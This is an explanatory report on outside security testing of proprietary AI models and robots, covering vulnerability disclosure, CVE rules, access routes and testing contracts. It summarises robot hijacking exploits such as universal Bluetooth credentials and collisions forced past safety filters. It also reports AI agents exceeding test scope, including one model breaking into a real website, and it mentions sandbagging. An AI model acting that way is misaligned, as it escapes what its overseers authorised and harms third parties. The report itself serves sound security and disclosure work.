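# Access Agreements and Vulnerability Disclosure for Outside Testing of Proprietary AI Models and Robots

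## What is tested, who is involved and how disclosure normally works

In outside testing, people who do not work for a robot's maker look for ways to make the robot fail or obey the wrong person. The practice comes from computer security, where testers and software companies have spent about thirty years working out how to report a weakness without revealing it to criminals first. Robots run software, so their makers have adopted the same practices. These practices do not fit robots perfectly, mostly because a robot often combines several companies' products and can physically injure people.

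### The layers of a humanoid robot

The Unitree G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree Robotics, is a good example. Working for the security company Alias Robotics, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took one apart and then examined its software, as reported in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*. A board behind the chest plate has a processor that runs Linux. A master program starts 22 services in a fixed order, with networking and updates early and gait, hand control and voice interaction later. A phone app connects to the robot over Bluetooth or the internet. Several services keep connections open to remote servers, and the chat function sends its traffic to an external conversational service.

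*Not an Accident* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one more layer that some humanoids have between the AI and the motors, a safety filter. A control policy, which may include a vision-language-action model (an AI model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements), first proposes a motion. The filter then computes a number, φ, from measurements such as the distance to an obstacle, with φ ≤ 0 meaning safe. If the robot gets too close, the filter replaces the proposed motion with the nearest one that satisfies a limit on how φ may change. Only the filter's output goes to the motors.

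| Layer | What it does | Who can change it for every robot | What the buyer holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | Interprets speech and images, chooses actions | The model supplier, or the vendor if it trained the model | A copy, or only a connection |
| Onboard software | Runs walking, sensing and updates | The vendor | A copy inside the robot |
| Wireless set-up | Connects a new robot to a phone or network | The vendor | The radio and its code |
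| Phone app | Sends commands, shows status | The vendor | A copy on the phone |
| Cloud service | Delivers updates, receives data, relays control | The vendor and its hosting company | An account |
| Motors and safety filter | Move the body and limit its movements | The vendor | The hardware and its settings |

The last column shows where a tester's authority becomes limited. A buyer can open the robot's chest, copy its storage and monitor the data it sends over the network, and Mayoral-Vilches worked on a robot that the testers owned. But the server receiving that data belongs to someone else and may hold other customers' data or relay commands to their robots. Buying a G1 does not by itself give the buyer permission to probe that server. Much the same applies to a model accessed over a network, whose supplier may not know of the robot's buyer. Even if the model runs on the robot, the buyer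 can study that copy but cannot correct the others.

In *SoK*, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) instead divide the humanoid by function into seven layers, from the physical machinery up to social interaction. They sorted 39 known attacks and 35 defences from 89 studies, and found that researchers had documented many weaknesses where people and robots interact but few tested defences there. They also stress that a fault in one layer can spread to others. Their scheme is probably better for finding weaknesses, but who can change a layer matters more when deciding whom to ask before testing and whom to tell afterwards.

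### The parties

The tester is any person or organisation outside the vendor that looks for weaknesses in its system, invited or not. The vendor makes the robot or the AI model and can change it. If the robot maker buys its model from another company, that company is a second vendor, and the robot maker may have little control over the model. The operator, such as a hospital, police force, warehouse or household, runs the robot. Bystanders share a room with the robot and usually have not agreed to anything. A coordinator, often a national cyber agency, passes reports between the others.

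CERT/CC, a coordination centre that has handled vulnerability reports since 1988, uses slightly different names in its guide to coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*. The guide splits the tester's role into finder and reporter, often the same person, and calls the operator a deployer. One organisation can hold two roles. A robot maker that runs its own cloud is both vendor and deployer of that cloud, so it can repair the server without waiting for anyone, but it may have to wait for each operator to install a repair to the robot.

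Model suppliers do not fit easily into this scheme. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) describes how specially made inputs can fool any classifier trained by gradient descent, a standard way of training AI models. The inventors of that training method could not repair anyone's product, and nobody had a list of the affected products. CERT/CC's five main roles also do not include bystanders, although they may be the ones who get hurt in a hospital corridor.

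### A vulnerability and an AI flaw

A vulnerability is a weakness in software, hardware or a cloud service that lets someone do what they are not authorised to do. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, also require that exploiting the weakness damages confidentiality, integrity or availability. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), for example, reports that the Bluetooth set-up on five Unitree robot models accepted one universal set of credentials, and that a coding defect behind it let anyone within radio range who knew them take full control of the robot.

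An AI flaw is unwanted behaviour of a trained model, whether or not any code is defective. For example, a visitor might tell a ward robot to park across a fire exit, and its model might comply even though nobody has broken in and all the code has run as written. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw as unexpected model behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope, and notes that the remedy may be retraining rather than a code patch. The vocabulary is not settled, and *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "flaw" as an umbrella term that includes vulnerabilities.

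It is not always clear whether a problem counts as a security vulnerability. Bao and colleagues describe a hospital robot that is delivering medication when another patient or a visitor asks it to fetch a glass of water. The request is legitimate, but the detour can leave the robot in a position from which its safety filter cannot prevent a collision, because the filter considers only the current step and its settings suit some tasks and rooms better than others. Such attacks succeeded against all seven filter algorithms the team tried, in simulation and on a real G1. The team calls this a security vulnerability, although the attack requires neither a coding error nor misbehaviour by the AI model. Under the CVE rules, numbering authorities that cannot decide should lean towards assigning a number, which would favour the team's reading.

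### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

In coordinated disclosure the tester tells the vendor first and publishes later, on a timetable both sides know. With everyone cooperating, it goes like this:

1. The tester sends the vendor a report that identifies the product and explains how to reproduce the problem. If the vendor does not answer, the report can go to a coordinator.
2. The vendor acknowledges it. During the embargo that follows, the tester keeps the weakness secret.
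3. The vendor reproduces the problem, or fails to, and ranks it against its other work.
4. The vendor develops a fix or a workaround, and the tester checks that it works.
5. The vendor writes an advisory for users, covering the affected products, the impact, the severity and the remedy.
6. A numbering authority assigns a CVE identifier, the weakness's public catalogue number. This can happen earlier, so that the advisory carries the number.
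7. Vendor and tester publish, and operators install the fix.

Real cases return to earlier steps and stall. CERT/CC reduces the process to two questions that everyone involved keeps asking: what should I do with this knowledge, and who else needs to know?

Two international standards set out the vendor's side of disclosure. ISO/IEC 29147, *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2018), covers receiving reports from outside and telling users about remedies. ISO/IEC 30111, *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability handling processes* (2019), covers the internal work in between, such as verification and developing the fix.

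ISO/IEC 29147 addresses vendors who choose to practise disclosure. The only element it requires in their published policies is a preferred means of contact. It recommends that policies also cover scope and credit for the tester. Legal considerations and a disclosure timeline are optional, though these are probably what a tester most wants to know. A vendor could meet the requirement by publishing only an email address, which would leave the tester unsure whether to expect a technical or a legal response.

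Both standards are due to change. ISO/IEC confirmed the 2018 edition of 29147 in 2024 and now lists it for revision. Comments closed on 25 February 2026 for a working draft to replace 30111, titled *Cybersecurity — Vulnerability handling and disclosure processes*. The draft covers anyone involved in handling vulnerabilities, while the 2019 edition covers only vendors, and the new title suggests that the two standards may be merged.

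### Catalogue numbers and severity scores

A CVE identifier lets a tester, a vendor and an operator confirm that they are discussing the same weakness. Numbering authorities, many of which are vendors, assign the identifiers. Under the CVE Program's current rules, which took effect on 25 August 2026, the authority whose remit fits best, often the vendor's own, gets the first chance to assign one. If the weakness is already public and that authority declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it does, another authority must assign an identifier within a further 72 hours. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs one such authority of last resort.

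Testers have less influence over the numbering before publication, because they have to go through a dispute procedure if the vendor's authority denies that the weakness is a vulnerability. A tester who keeps an embargo therefore gives up some of that influence.

Several of the rules bear directly on robots:

- An authority may not refuse a number merely because the product is a cloud service or uses AI.
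- Physical attacks generally do not count unless the product claims to resist them. Reaching a chip by opening the chest is no vulnerability in itself, whereas defeating a check that admits only approved software at start-up should be one.
- Products that share the same vulnerable code share one number, so a single entry can cover several robot models.
- A vendor's authority must offer a way to request a number without terms that would obstruct assignment or publication. If it does not, it loses its first claim. That limits how far a vendor can use confidentiality terms to keep a weakness out of the catalogue.

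AI companies are now also joining the numbering system. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, initially planned for six months, would let them number vulnerabilities that their models find in other companies' products. They must notify the maker before going public. Where the maker has no numbering authority, they may assign a number and publish the entry after 72 hours if nobody else has. They should also keep avoidable exposure low, but three days is very little time for a small robot company that has never received such a report.

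Most catalogue entries also receive a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* warns that the score measures severity, not risk. In version 4.0, Base metrics describe the weakness itself, Threat metrics describe what attackers are doing with it, and Environmental metrics describe where the product runs. A fourth group, the Supplemental metrics, adds information without changing the score, according to FIRST, the association of security teams that owns CVSS.

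Robots can injure people, so it matters how a vulnerability's severity score accounts for safety. SecurityWeek reported that CVSS version 4.0 added safety metrics and values to the Supplemental and Environmental groups. The Supplemental metrics do not change the score, and someone who knows the site has to fill in the Environmental ones. A vendor's published Base score can therefore be the same for a robot in a locked laboratory and one beside a hospital bed.

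### Publishing at once, or never

Testers have alternatives to coordination, and CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* explains the reasoning behind them. One is full disclosure, in which the tester publishes everything, sometimes without warning the vendor. Defenders argue that this fully informs users, who can then press the vendor to act, and lets other researchers check the finding. The drawback is that attackers can read it the same day, before there is a fix.

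The other extreme is permanent secrecy, sometimes under a non-disclosure agreement. It spares the vendor bad press and protects trade secrets, and some testers sincerely hope that no attacker will find what they found. CERT/CC notes that data on the outcomes are hard to come by, since the weaknesses stay hidden. There seems to be little basis for the testers' hope, because if one person can find a weakness, so can another.

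In between, a vendor can warn its customers privately, or publish enough for users to protect themselves while withholding the technical details. Private warnings work only if the vendor can reach every customer. A maker with a few hundred humanoids in the field might manage that more easily than a phone maker, at least until owners start reselling the robots, but its warnings still would not reach bystanders.

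### What a body changes

A hijacked humanoid robot can leak files as a laptop can, but it can also injure someone by falling on them. As of August 2025, Surve and colleagues knew of no major, publicly documented attack on a humanoid, so concern about injury rests largely on demonstrations such as the collisions that Bao and colleagues produced. These demonstrations are good evidence that the harm is possible, but little evidence of how often it will happen.

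Repairs are slower too. CERT/CC says that fixing an embedded device may take a firmware upgrade or even physical replacement, and that both tend to happen slowly, if at all. Mayoral-Vilches, citing an earlier review, reports that robot vulnerabilities stay open for several years on average. An embargo long enough for a website can easily expire while most affected robots still run the old software.

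When robots share a secret, a tester who extracts it from one robot has it for all of them. Mayoral-Vilches judged the G1's security architecture probably the most elaborate in any commercial robot so far, but still found that one layer of the encryption on its configuration files used the same key in every G1. (Another layer, tied to the individual robot's hardware, held.) The universal Bluetooth credentials were worse, since they worked across five models. To change a shared secret, the vendor has to update every robot, and a tester who publishes it before then exposes the whole fleet.

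Operators did not build the systems they run. The doctoral thesis *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) argues that robot vendors' lack of accountability shifts the security burden onto end users. CERT/CC's experience suggests that part of the problem is inexperience, because companies with deep skill in safety engineering often connect their products to networks before they have learned network security. Either way, a hospital can install the vendor's update or take the robot off the ward, but it cannot write the update itself.

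## How outside testers get hold of a robot or its model

How testers obtain a robot largely determines what they can examine. In black-box testing, they see only inputs and outputs, for example by speaking to a robot and watching what it does. In grey-box testing, they have partial access to the internals, such as the robot's compiled programs or a login to its operating system. In white-box testing, they have the source code or, for an AI model, the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training.

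One robot can combine these levels of access. The owner of a Unitree G1 can study its onboard software but can only query the ChatGPT language model that interprets its voice commands, according to *39C3*, heise online's report on a December 2025 talk by the security company Darknavy.

| Route | What the tester can usually inspect | Cost | Terms that apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a robot | Hardware, onboard code, outgoing data | Full price | Terms of sale and software licence |
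| Borrowing an operator's robot | Often only its behaviour | The operator's time | The operator's contract with the vendor |
| Developer or research edition | As for buying, plus control interfaces | Full price, sometimes discounted | Limits on commercial use |
| Trusted-tester programme | Whatever the vendor allows | An invitation | A private contract |
| Public model interface | Inputs and outputs | A free quota or usage fees | Developer terms |
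| Competition | The parts an attacker could reach | Preparation, sometimes a track record | Contest rules |

### Buying, borrowing and research editions

Robot prices vary widely. iFixit's *Unitree Go2 Is A Relatively Affordable Robot Dog. But Is It Repairable?* gives a starting price of $1,600 for the Go2, Unitree's robot dog. When online sales of Spot, Boston Dynamics' robot dog, began in 2020, CBS News reported a price of just under $75,000. 1X charges $20,000, or $499 a month, for NEO, its home humanoid.

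A robot's owner can see much of the data it handles. For ten minutes, the *Cybersecurity AI* team recorded a G1's outgoing data inside the robot, where it was not yet encrypted. *Cybersecurity AI* reports that the robot sent out battery readings, joint temperatures and lists of running services every five minutes. The team also saw audio and video channels inside the robot, but could not confirm that anyone was using them for surveillance. The vendor's cloud logs might have shown whether anyone was, but none of the six routes normally includes them.

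Borrowing a robot from an operator is cheaper, but the operator can grant a tester only the rights it holds. Under Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023, version dated 11 December 2025), the robot remains the company's property. The customer may not reverse engineer it (take it apart to learn how it works), let anyone else try, or give copies of the software to third parties. The customer also needs written consent to sublease it. A tester hired by the customer could perhaps do black-box testing, which means operating the robot as its user guide describes and observing what happens. In *Vulnerability Reporting*, Boston Dynamics invites outside reports, but on condition that testers do not compromise products they do not own.

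Research editions are more open by design. Qiao (2025), in *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*, cites a robotics engineer who said about 80% of Unitree's quadrupeds went into research, education and consumer use in 2024. These robots often shipped with remote login and low-level control available, to make debugging easier. Boston Dynamics sells a research licence that lets users program Spot joint by joint.

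These editions come with limits on use. UBTECH restricts its Walker Tienkung humanoid to research unless the user has lawfully developed it further for a commercial purpose. A university that buys a Spot at the academic discount may use it only for academic work. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale*, in both the 2020 and 11 December 2025 versions, allow the company to disable the robot if the university breaks this rule. A university that lent its discounted Spot to a security firm for a commercial test would risk having it disabled.

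### Two researchers and a Go2

*From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes testing on a small budget. Olivier Laflamme and a fellow researcher, Ruikai, split the cost of a Go2 and worked on it for seven days in Ruikai's home. They also bought a $400 controller to demonstrate an attack triggered by pressing a button. If they paid the starting price for the robot, the hardware cost about $2,000.

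Other owners helped them. RoboVerse, a community that develops for Unitree robots and reverse engineers them, already had a way around the restrictions in firmware version 1.1.7. Laflamme and Ruikai used another developer's recovery script to install that version on their robot, then logged in with UniPwn, a published exploit for the Bluetooth weakness in Unitree's robots. This gave them grey-box access without Unitree's help. The robot had arrived on 24 October 2025, and by 26 October they had found a way to run their own code on it with full control.

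The testers used an old vulnerability to get the access they needed to find a new one. A robot that many people have studied is therefore easier to study again, even if its software is no less secure than a competitor's.

Testers who rely on community tools can also test only the versions those tools can open. When Unitree asked the pair to try version 1.1.11, their first attack failed, and they had to find another. Laflamme warns that the list of affected versions is incomplete, because the pair did not have every model and firmware release.

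Owners have a reason besides security to do this work when a vendor sells one machine at several prices and separates the versions in software. According to Hackaday's *Unitree Humanoid Robot Exploit Looks Like a Bad One* (2025), people used an earlier Unitree weakness to unlock expensive features of the Go1 robot dog for free. The Darknavy researchers spent two weeks getting through the software protection on the G1's movement controls, heise online reports, and unlocked functions that Unitree had disabled in the cheaper "Air" version.

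### Testing the model without the robot

Google restricts access to Gemini Robotics, Google DeepMind's vision-language-action model. A March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's article *Gemini Robotics* lists four trusted testers: Agile Robots, Agility Robotics, Boston Dynamics and Enchanted Tools. The list may be incomplete, but all four are robot companies, which have more reason to find out whether the model works on their machines than to publish its failures.

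The contracts for that programme are not public. Under the terms Google Cloud (2024) published for a different trusted-tester programme, Google may use the data that testers opt to share and owns any resulting improvements. The robotics contracts may differ.

A related model, Gemini Robotics-ER, is open to developers. "ER" stands for embodied reasoning, which means reasoning about physical scenes. Google's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* gives an example in which a developer sends an image and a question and receives labelled points in the image. A tester can use this to check whether the model recognises, for instance, a fire exit, but not how a particular robot would then move, because that also depends on the vendor's software and safety filter.

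Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), Google may use prompts and responses from the unpaid service to improve its products, and human reviewers may read them. A tester who wants to keep an unreported AI flaw confidential should probably use the paid service. Google does not use paid customers' prompts to improve its products, although it logs them for a limited time to detect abuse.

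*Unitree GO2 Pro Embodied AI Stack Survey* (Tachi, 2026) lists UnifoLM-VLA-0, a vision-language-action model trained on Unitree robots that the company released as open source. This gives testers white-box access to a robot model without buying a robot. A flaw in the released model may not exist in the software on a customer's Go2, so a tester would still have to check for it on the robot itself.

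### Competitions

Hacking contests let testers attack a product with permission from its owner or the organiser, often for prize money. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* reports that participants at GEEKCon in Shanghai showed compromised robots spreading an attack to other robots.

The large Pwn2Own contests have not given robots a comparable place. *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (Childs, 2026) listed seven categories for the October 2026 contest, including phones, printers and AI coding tools, but none for robots. The organisers had also dropped most consumer devices. Entrants needed at least $15,000 in past payments from the organisers' programmes, though up to ten places were open to newcomers, and entries were capped at 80. In the coding-tool category, tricking the model into bad output did not count unless it crossed a security boundary.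 The same rule in a robot category would exclude many AI flaws.

Tesla has more experience with hacking contests than most robot makers. It has worked with the organisers since 2019 and sponsored the January 2026 car-hacking contest in Tokyo, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Automotive Returns to Tokyo with Expanded Chargers and More* (2025). Car contests do not give testers access to Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, but the company clearly knows how to run this kind of arrangement.

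### What the terms forbid

The public terms differ most on reverse engineering, which is also what testers like Laflamme depend on.

| Vendor and product | Reverse engineering | Benchmarking | Publication | Harmful use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Dynamics, Spot | Banned, along with teardown | No clause in the lease or the buyer's covenants | Customers may not put the software in the public domain | No weapons, intimidation or illegal use |
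| Unitree, robot dogs | Not named, but no unauthorised disassembly or modification | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No terrorism, military use or weapons of mass destruction |
| 1X, NEO pre-orders | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Personal, domestic use only |
| Google, Gemini API | Banned, including extraction of weights | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No bypassing of safety features, no safety-critical robot work |

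The table omits Figure because its customer terms do not appear to be public. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, lists only a privacy policy for Figure. The 1X row is provisional because 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) refer to separate terms of sale that the customer sees only at the time of purchase. A tester therefore has to put down a deposit before learning whether those terms allow testing.

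Boston Dynamics forbids buyers to "directly or indirectly" attempt to decompile, disassemble, tear down, reverse engineer or copy Spot or its software. ANYbotics' *General Terms and Conditions of Sale* contain almost the same wording, which suggests that the ban is boilerplate rather than a considered policy on security research. Under Boston Dynamics' terms, neither the company nor the buyer normally owes the other indirect damages, but this protection does not apply to breaches of the ban. Whether breaking such a clause is also unlawful depends on the country.

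The company can also disable a Spot if its owner uses it for certain purposes, including as a weapon or for an "ultra-hazardous" purpose. Reverse engineering is not one of the listed uses, but a demonstration like the Darknavy team's, which made a hijacked G1 punch a test dummy, might count as a prohibited use if done with a Spot. In 2020 a Boston Dynamics vice president told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by NDTV, that the company could also refuse to renew a violator's licence, which would eventually deactivate the robot.

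Unitree's disclaimer for its robot dogs is looser, though the company reserves the final right to interpret it. In practice, testers may mainly risk losing the warranty. Under Unitree's *Terms & Policies*, opening the shell without permission voids the warranty, which also does not cover damage from customers' own programs in developer mode.

Google's ban on bypassing safety features prohibits a standard test of AI models, in which testers use prompts to try to get around a model's safeguards. The robotics clause also prohibits safety-critical work in settings such as healthcare. A tester could probably use the model to run a robot in a mock ward, but could not do so among patients.

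Whether testers may publish their findings is harder to determine, because restrictions can appear in a related document. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* generally forbid customers from disclosing a preview model's output to third parties, which would stop a tester from publishing examples of a flaw. Gemini Robotics ER 2.0 is exempt when customers use it on Google's enterprise platform. A tester therefore has to check the terms for the specific model and service.

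### Why rented robots escape testing

Some of the best-known humanoids are not for sale. Figure rents its robots for about $1,000 a month each, including maintenance and updates, according to Sacra's *Figure AI*. According to Sacra's *Figure's Robot-as-a-Service Strategy*, Agility offers an all-inclusive subscription, while Apptronik both rents and sells its robots.

Outside testers cannot easily get a Figure robot, even though a month with one would cost less than a Go2. They would need Figure to accept them as customers, or a customer such as BMW to lend them a robot from its production line, where Figure's machines have worked ten-hour shifts. Lending one would put the customer's production and its relationship with Figure at risk.

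A customer who leases Spot from Boston Dynamics could lose a lot by helping outside testers. The company may inspect the robot on ten days' notice. "Credible information" that the customer intends to violate a material term counts as a default, even if nobody has opened the robot yet. Boston Dynamics can then repossess the robot and demand the rent for the whole remaining term. Other vendors' leases may be milder, but few are available to compare.

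Renting also prevents a second-hand market, since the robots go back to the vendor. 1X's pre-order terms forbid resale even of a robot bought outright. Unitree, by contrast, opened a shop in a Beijing mall (Beijing Municipal Government, *Here Comes World's First Unitree Store*, 2026), and by February 2026 its humanoids were on sale through Amazon.

### What vulnerability counts measure

All this makes it risky to compare vendors by their public vulnerabilities. As a rough model, the number of published vulnerabilities is

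N = E × r × p

where E is the hours that outsiders spend testing, r is the number of vulnerabilities they find per hour, and p is the share they publish. Only r says much about security. Suppose testers spend 1,000 hours on one robot and publish ten vulnerabilities, then spend 20 hours on another and publish one. The first robot has ten times the count, but testers found vulnerabilities five times as fast in the second.

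Real figures for E are scarce, but there is some evidence that availability matters. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that in September 2025 a Unitree weakness became, to the magazine's knowledge, the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid. Unitree's robots were also the easiest for testers to buy. Qiao reports that Darknavy took control of a quadruped from Deep Robotics, a less studied maker, within an hour. This suggests that a maker can have few reported weaknesses simply because nobody has looked for them, though one quick success does not establish that Deep Robotics is worse than Unitree.

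The high rating that Alias Robotics gave the G1's security deserves little weight. The comparison table in *Cybersecurity AI* lists the G1 as having no hardcoded secrets, even though robots across the fleet share keys, and the paper does not explain how the team calculated the industry average.

There is also evidence that Unitree's problems are more than a side effect of attention. The Darknavy team found that the G1's radio link had no encryption and very weak authentication, and Unitree replied that only the next generation of hardware could fix it. The missing encryption is a real weakness regardless of how many people look for it. The team contrasted Unitree with Boston Dynamics, which had presented detailed security plans, heise online reports, though plans are not test results. The open developer interfaces that attract researchers can also let attackers in, so availability and insecurity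 can share a cause.

Vulnerability counts are unreliable because they depend on the unit used. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-35027* covers the Go2, G1, H1 and B2, so it counts as one vulnerability by entry and four by affected model.

A low count of published vulnerabilities therefore mostly reflects how hard a robot is for outsiders to obtain, but a high count also reflects real weaknesses. Unitree's published vulnerabilities are good evidence of weaknesses in its robots, but they do little to show that a robot outsiders cannot obtain is any safer.

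## Contracts for testing before release

An access agreement is a contract that gives a tester access to a system and sets out what the tester may do, must keep secret and may publish. The parties can negotiate it, unlike the standard terms that come with a purchased robot, and it can cover a product not yet on sale. AI laboratories have the most developed practice, so the best evidence concerns models that are not built into robots.

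In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel call testers under contract "second-party" evaluators and reserve "third-party" for researchers who have no contract with the company. AI companies tend to call both groups "third-party". The distinction is useful because a tester under contract usually gets deeper access and gives up some freedom in return.

Early agreements gave testers little access and little freedom to disclose what they found. METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, ran pilot evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. It later explained in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had done all of this work under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the laboratories. It also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, and asked people not to say that it had "audited" either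 model.

More of the contract language is now public. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces excerpts from its agreements with testers. The excerpts cover confidentiality, publication and some ownership terms, but not liability, insurance or termination. The evidence on those clauses comes from how tests have gone.

| Clause | What the vendor protects | What the tester needs |
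|---|---|---|
| Authorisation and scope | Systems and people outside the test | Written permission for everything the test may touch |
| Depth and length of access | Trade secrets, the release date | Enough access and time to find rare failures |
| Safeguards | A model that could help criminals | Versions with safeguards on and off |
| Data and logs | Designs, other customers' data | Records that explain a result |
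| Confidentiality | Unreleased products | Freedom to warn people at risk |
| Review before publication | Secrets, factual accuracy | A deadline and control of the conclusions |
| Ownership of results | Work it has paid for | The right to reuse methods and findings |
| Payment | Its budget | Money that does not depend on the result |
| Liability and insurance | Its assets if something goes wrong | Cover for accidents within the rules |
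| Termination | The power to stop a dangerous test | The right to keep what it has already found |

### Authorisation and scope

Testers need written authorisation for every system involved, because without it a test can look the same as a break-in. A vendor can cause testers to miss serious flaws by authorising too little. If Unitree had invited testers to examine only its robots' walking software, they would not have been allowed to examine the Bluetooth set-up, where the universal credentials were.

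A test's boundaries can also be incomplete. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two incidents that OpenAI's testing partners found in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, had told AI agents which simulated networks they could attack and had named several systems as out of bounds. It had also given them live internet access to download tools, but had not explicitly told them how they could and could not use it. Agents went beyond the scope of the test in 19 recorded events, two of them involving an OpenAI model. UK AISI thinks the missing instruction may have contributed.

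The second incident happened at Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left them connected. The fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real website.

OpenAI had given both testers permission, but it could not give permission on behalf of the website's owner. Similarly, a robot vendor could not authorize testing of a neighbour's wireless network or a model supplier's servers.

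UK AISI contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it on 28 July, but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August. OpenAI has since promised to review how it agrees on scope, stop conditions and incident notification. A six-day delay may be acceptable for a contained software test, but it would be far too long for a fault in a robot that other customers were using.

### Depth, time and safeguards

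*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed. It proposes three access levels. AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information about the model, AL2 combines grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 combines white-box access with comprehensive information.

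More access makes testers less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but it exposes more about the model. With grey-box access, for example, testers may see the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, and can use them to work out its size and some of its architecture. As a compromise, Charnock and colleagues suggest interfaces that let testers run some of the deeper analyses without holding the model's weights.

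The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets expectations for outside testing but would not settle a dispute about access. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, signatories owe outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, where "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. They match these three standards to access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3, so by their reading a company could sometimes satisfy the code with black-box access (AL1). They think that level might suit a minor update or a low-risk model.

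The other document is AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, which sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. As quoted by Charnock and colleagues, it requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". This is arguably more useful to a tester, because it ties access to whatever the vendor wants assessed. A robot maker that wanted outsiders to evaluate its safety filter would have to give them access to the filter. But Charnock and colleagues point out that neither document explains when a particular method of access is necessary.

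Outside testers often have little time. UK AISI and Apollo Research, another organisation that evaluates models, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. But METR's *Updates* list two three-week exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which testers attacked the systems that monitor the companies' own AI agents. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises.

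Robots need even more time than models. If a failure occurs with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing it at least once in n trials is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure occurs once in 1,000 trials, a tester needs about 3,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A script could send a language model that many prompts in an afternoon. A humanoid robot that takes five minutes per trial, including resetting the room, can complete 96 trials in an eight-hour day, so 3,000 trials would take about 31 working days. A two-week test would have only about a 62% chance of revealing the failure. Deeper access partly makes up for this, because a tester who can read the software may find the cause without waiting for the robot to fail.

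The contract also has to specify which safeguards are on. OpenAI normally gives testers models close to the released product, but for some tests it also provides "helpful-only" models, which answer any request, even a harmful one. Testers in cybersecurity and biology have used models both with and without safeguards. Testing without safeguards can reveal capabilities that refusals would hide, but it provides little information about what customers will experience.

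Switching off the safety filter of a real humanoid could injure someone. It is safer to leave the filter on and record every motion the AI model proposes before the filter changes it. This shows the tester what the model would have done and whether the filter caught it. Tests with the filter off can take place in simulation. The filter itself also needs testing, since Bao and colleagues caused their collisions while it was working.

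### Data and logs

A tester who sees only a robot's behaviour may be unable to tell a deliberate choice from a sensor fault. AI laboratories face a similar problem with sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly because it detects a test. OpenAI has therefore let several testers read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. For a humanoid, equivalent access would include camera images, instructions, proposed motions and motor commands, all timestamped by synchronised clocks.

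The vendor may also log the tester's work. A vendor that can see a tester's prompts can prepare for them or train its next model on them. OpenAI offers "zero-data retention where needed", meaning it does not store what the tester sends. A humanoid robot that sends data to its vendor's servers every few minutes would reveal much of a test while it was under way, so the agreement should either require that connection to be cut or forbid the vendor to use the data.

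Updates can also undermine a test. Charnock and colleagues stress that others can replicate a result only if they have stable access to the same model. If a robot installs new software on the sixth day of a test, the tester has in effect run two shorter tests on different versions of the product.

### Confidentiality

OpenAI's definition of confidential information covers its technology and business, the tester's own work product and the terms of the agreement. A tester bound by this clause would need OpenAI's permission to tell readers about the contract's other limits on disclosure.

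The tester must also use the information only to perform services for OpenAI. Taken literally, that would stop a tester from warning another company whose model has the same flaw, although Longpre and Appel note that flaws often transfer between similar systems. One excerpt allows disclosures that a law or court order requires. None of the published text allows a voluntary report to a regulator or a coordinator, though other parts of the contracts may. With a robot, this gap could keep an operator such as a hospital from learning of a danger that the tester and vendor know about.

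Vendors have reason to worry about leaks. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and had later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how METR sorts information into six levels of sensitivity, gives each unreleased model an animal codename, and lets only the researchers evaluating a model see its output. It also lists easy slips, including confirming that METR does *not* have access to something, since people can then work out by elimination what it does have access to.

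These rules seem sensible, but they keep some of the best-informed outsiders out of parts of the public debate, because METR's staff may use only public information when they comment on an AI company.

### Review before publication

OpenAI's publication clause requires testers to submit work for "review and approval in writing" before publishing or disclosing it. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published clause does not limit the review to those grounds. It also sets no deadline, so OpenAI could block a paper simply by not replying.

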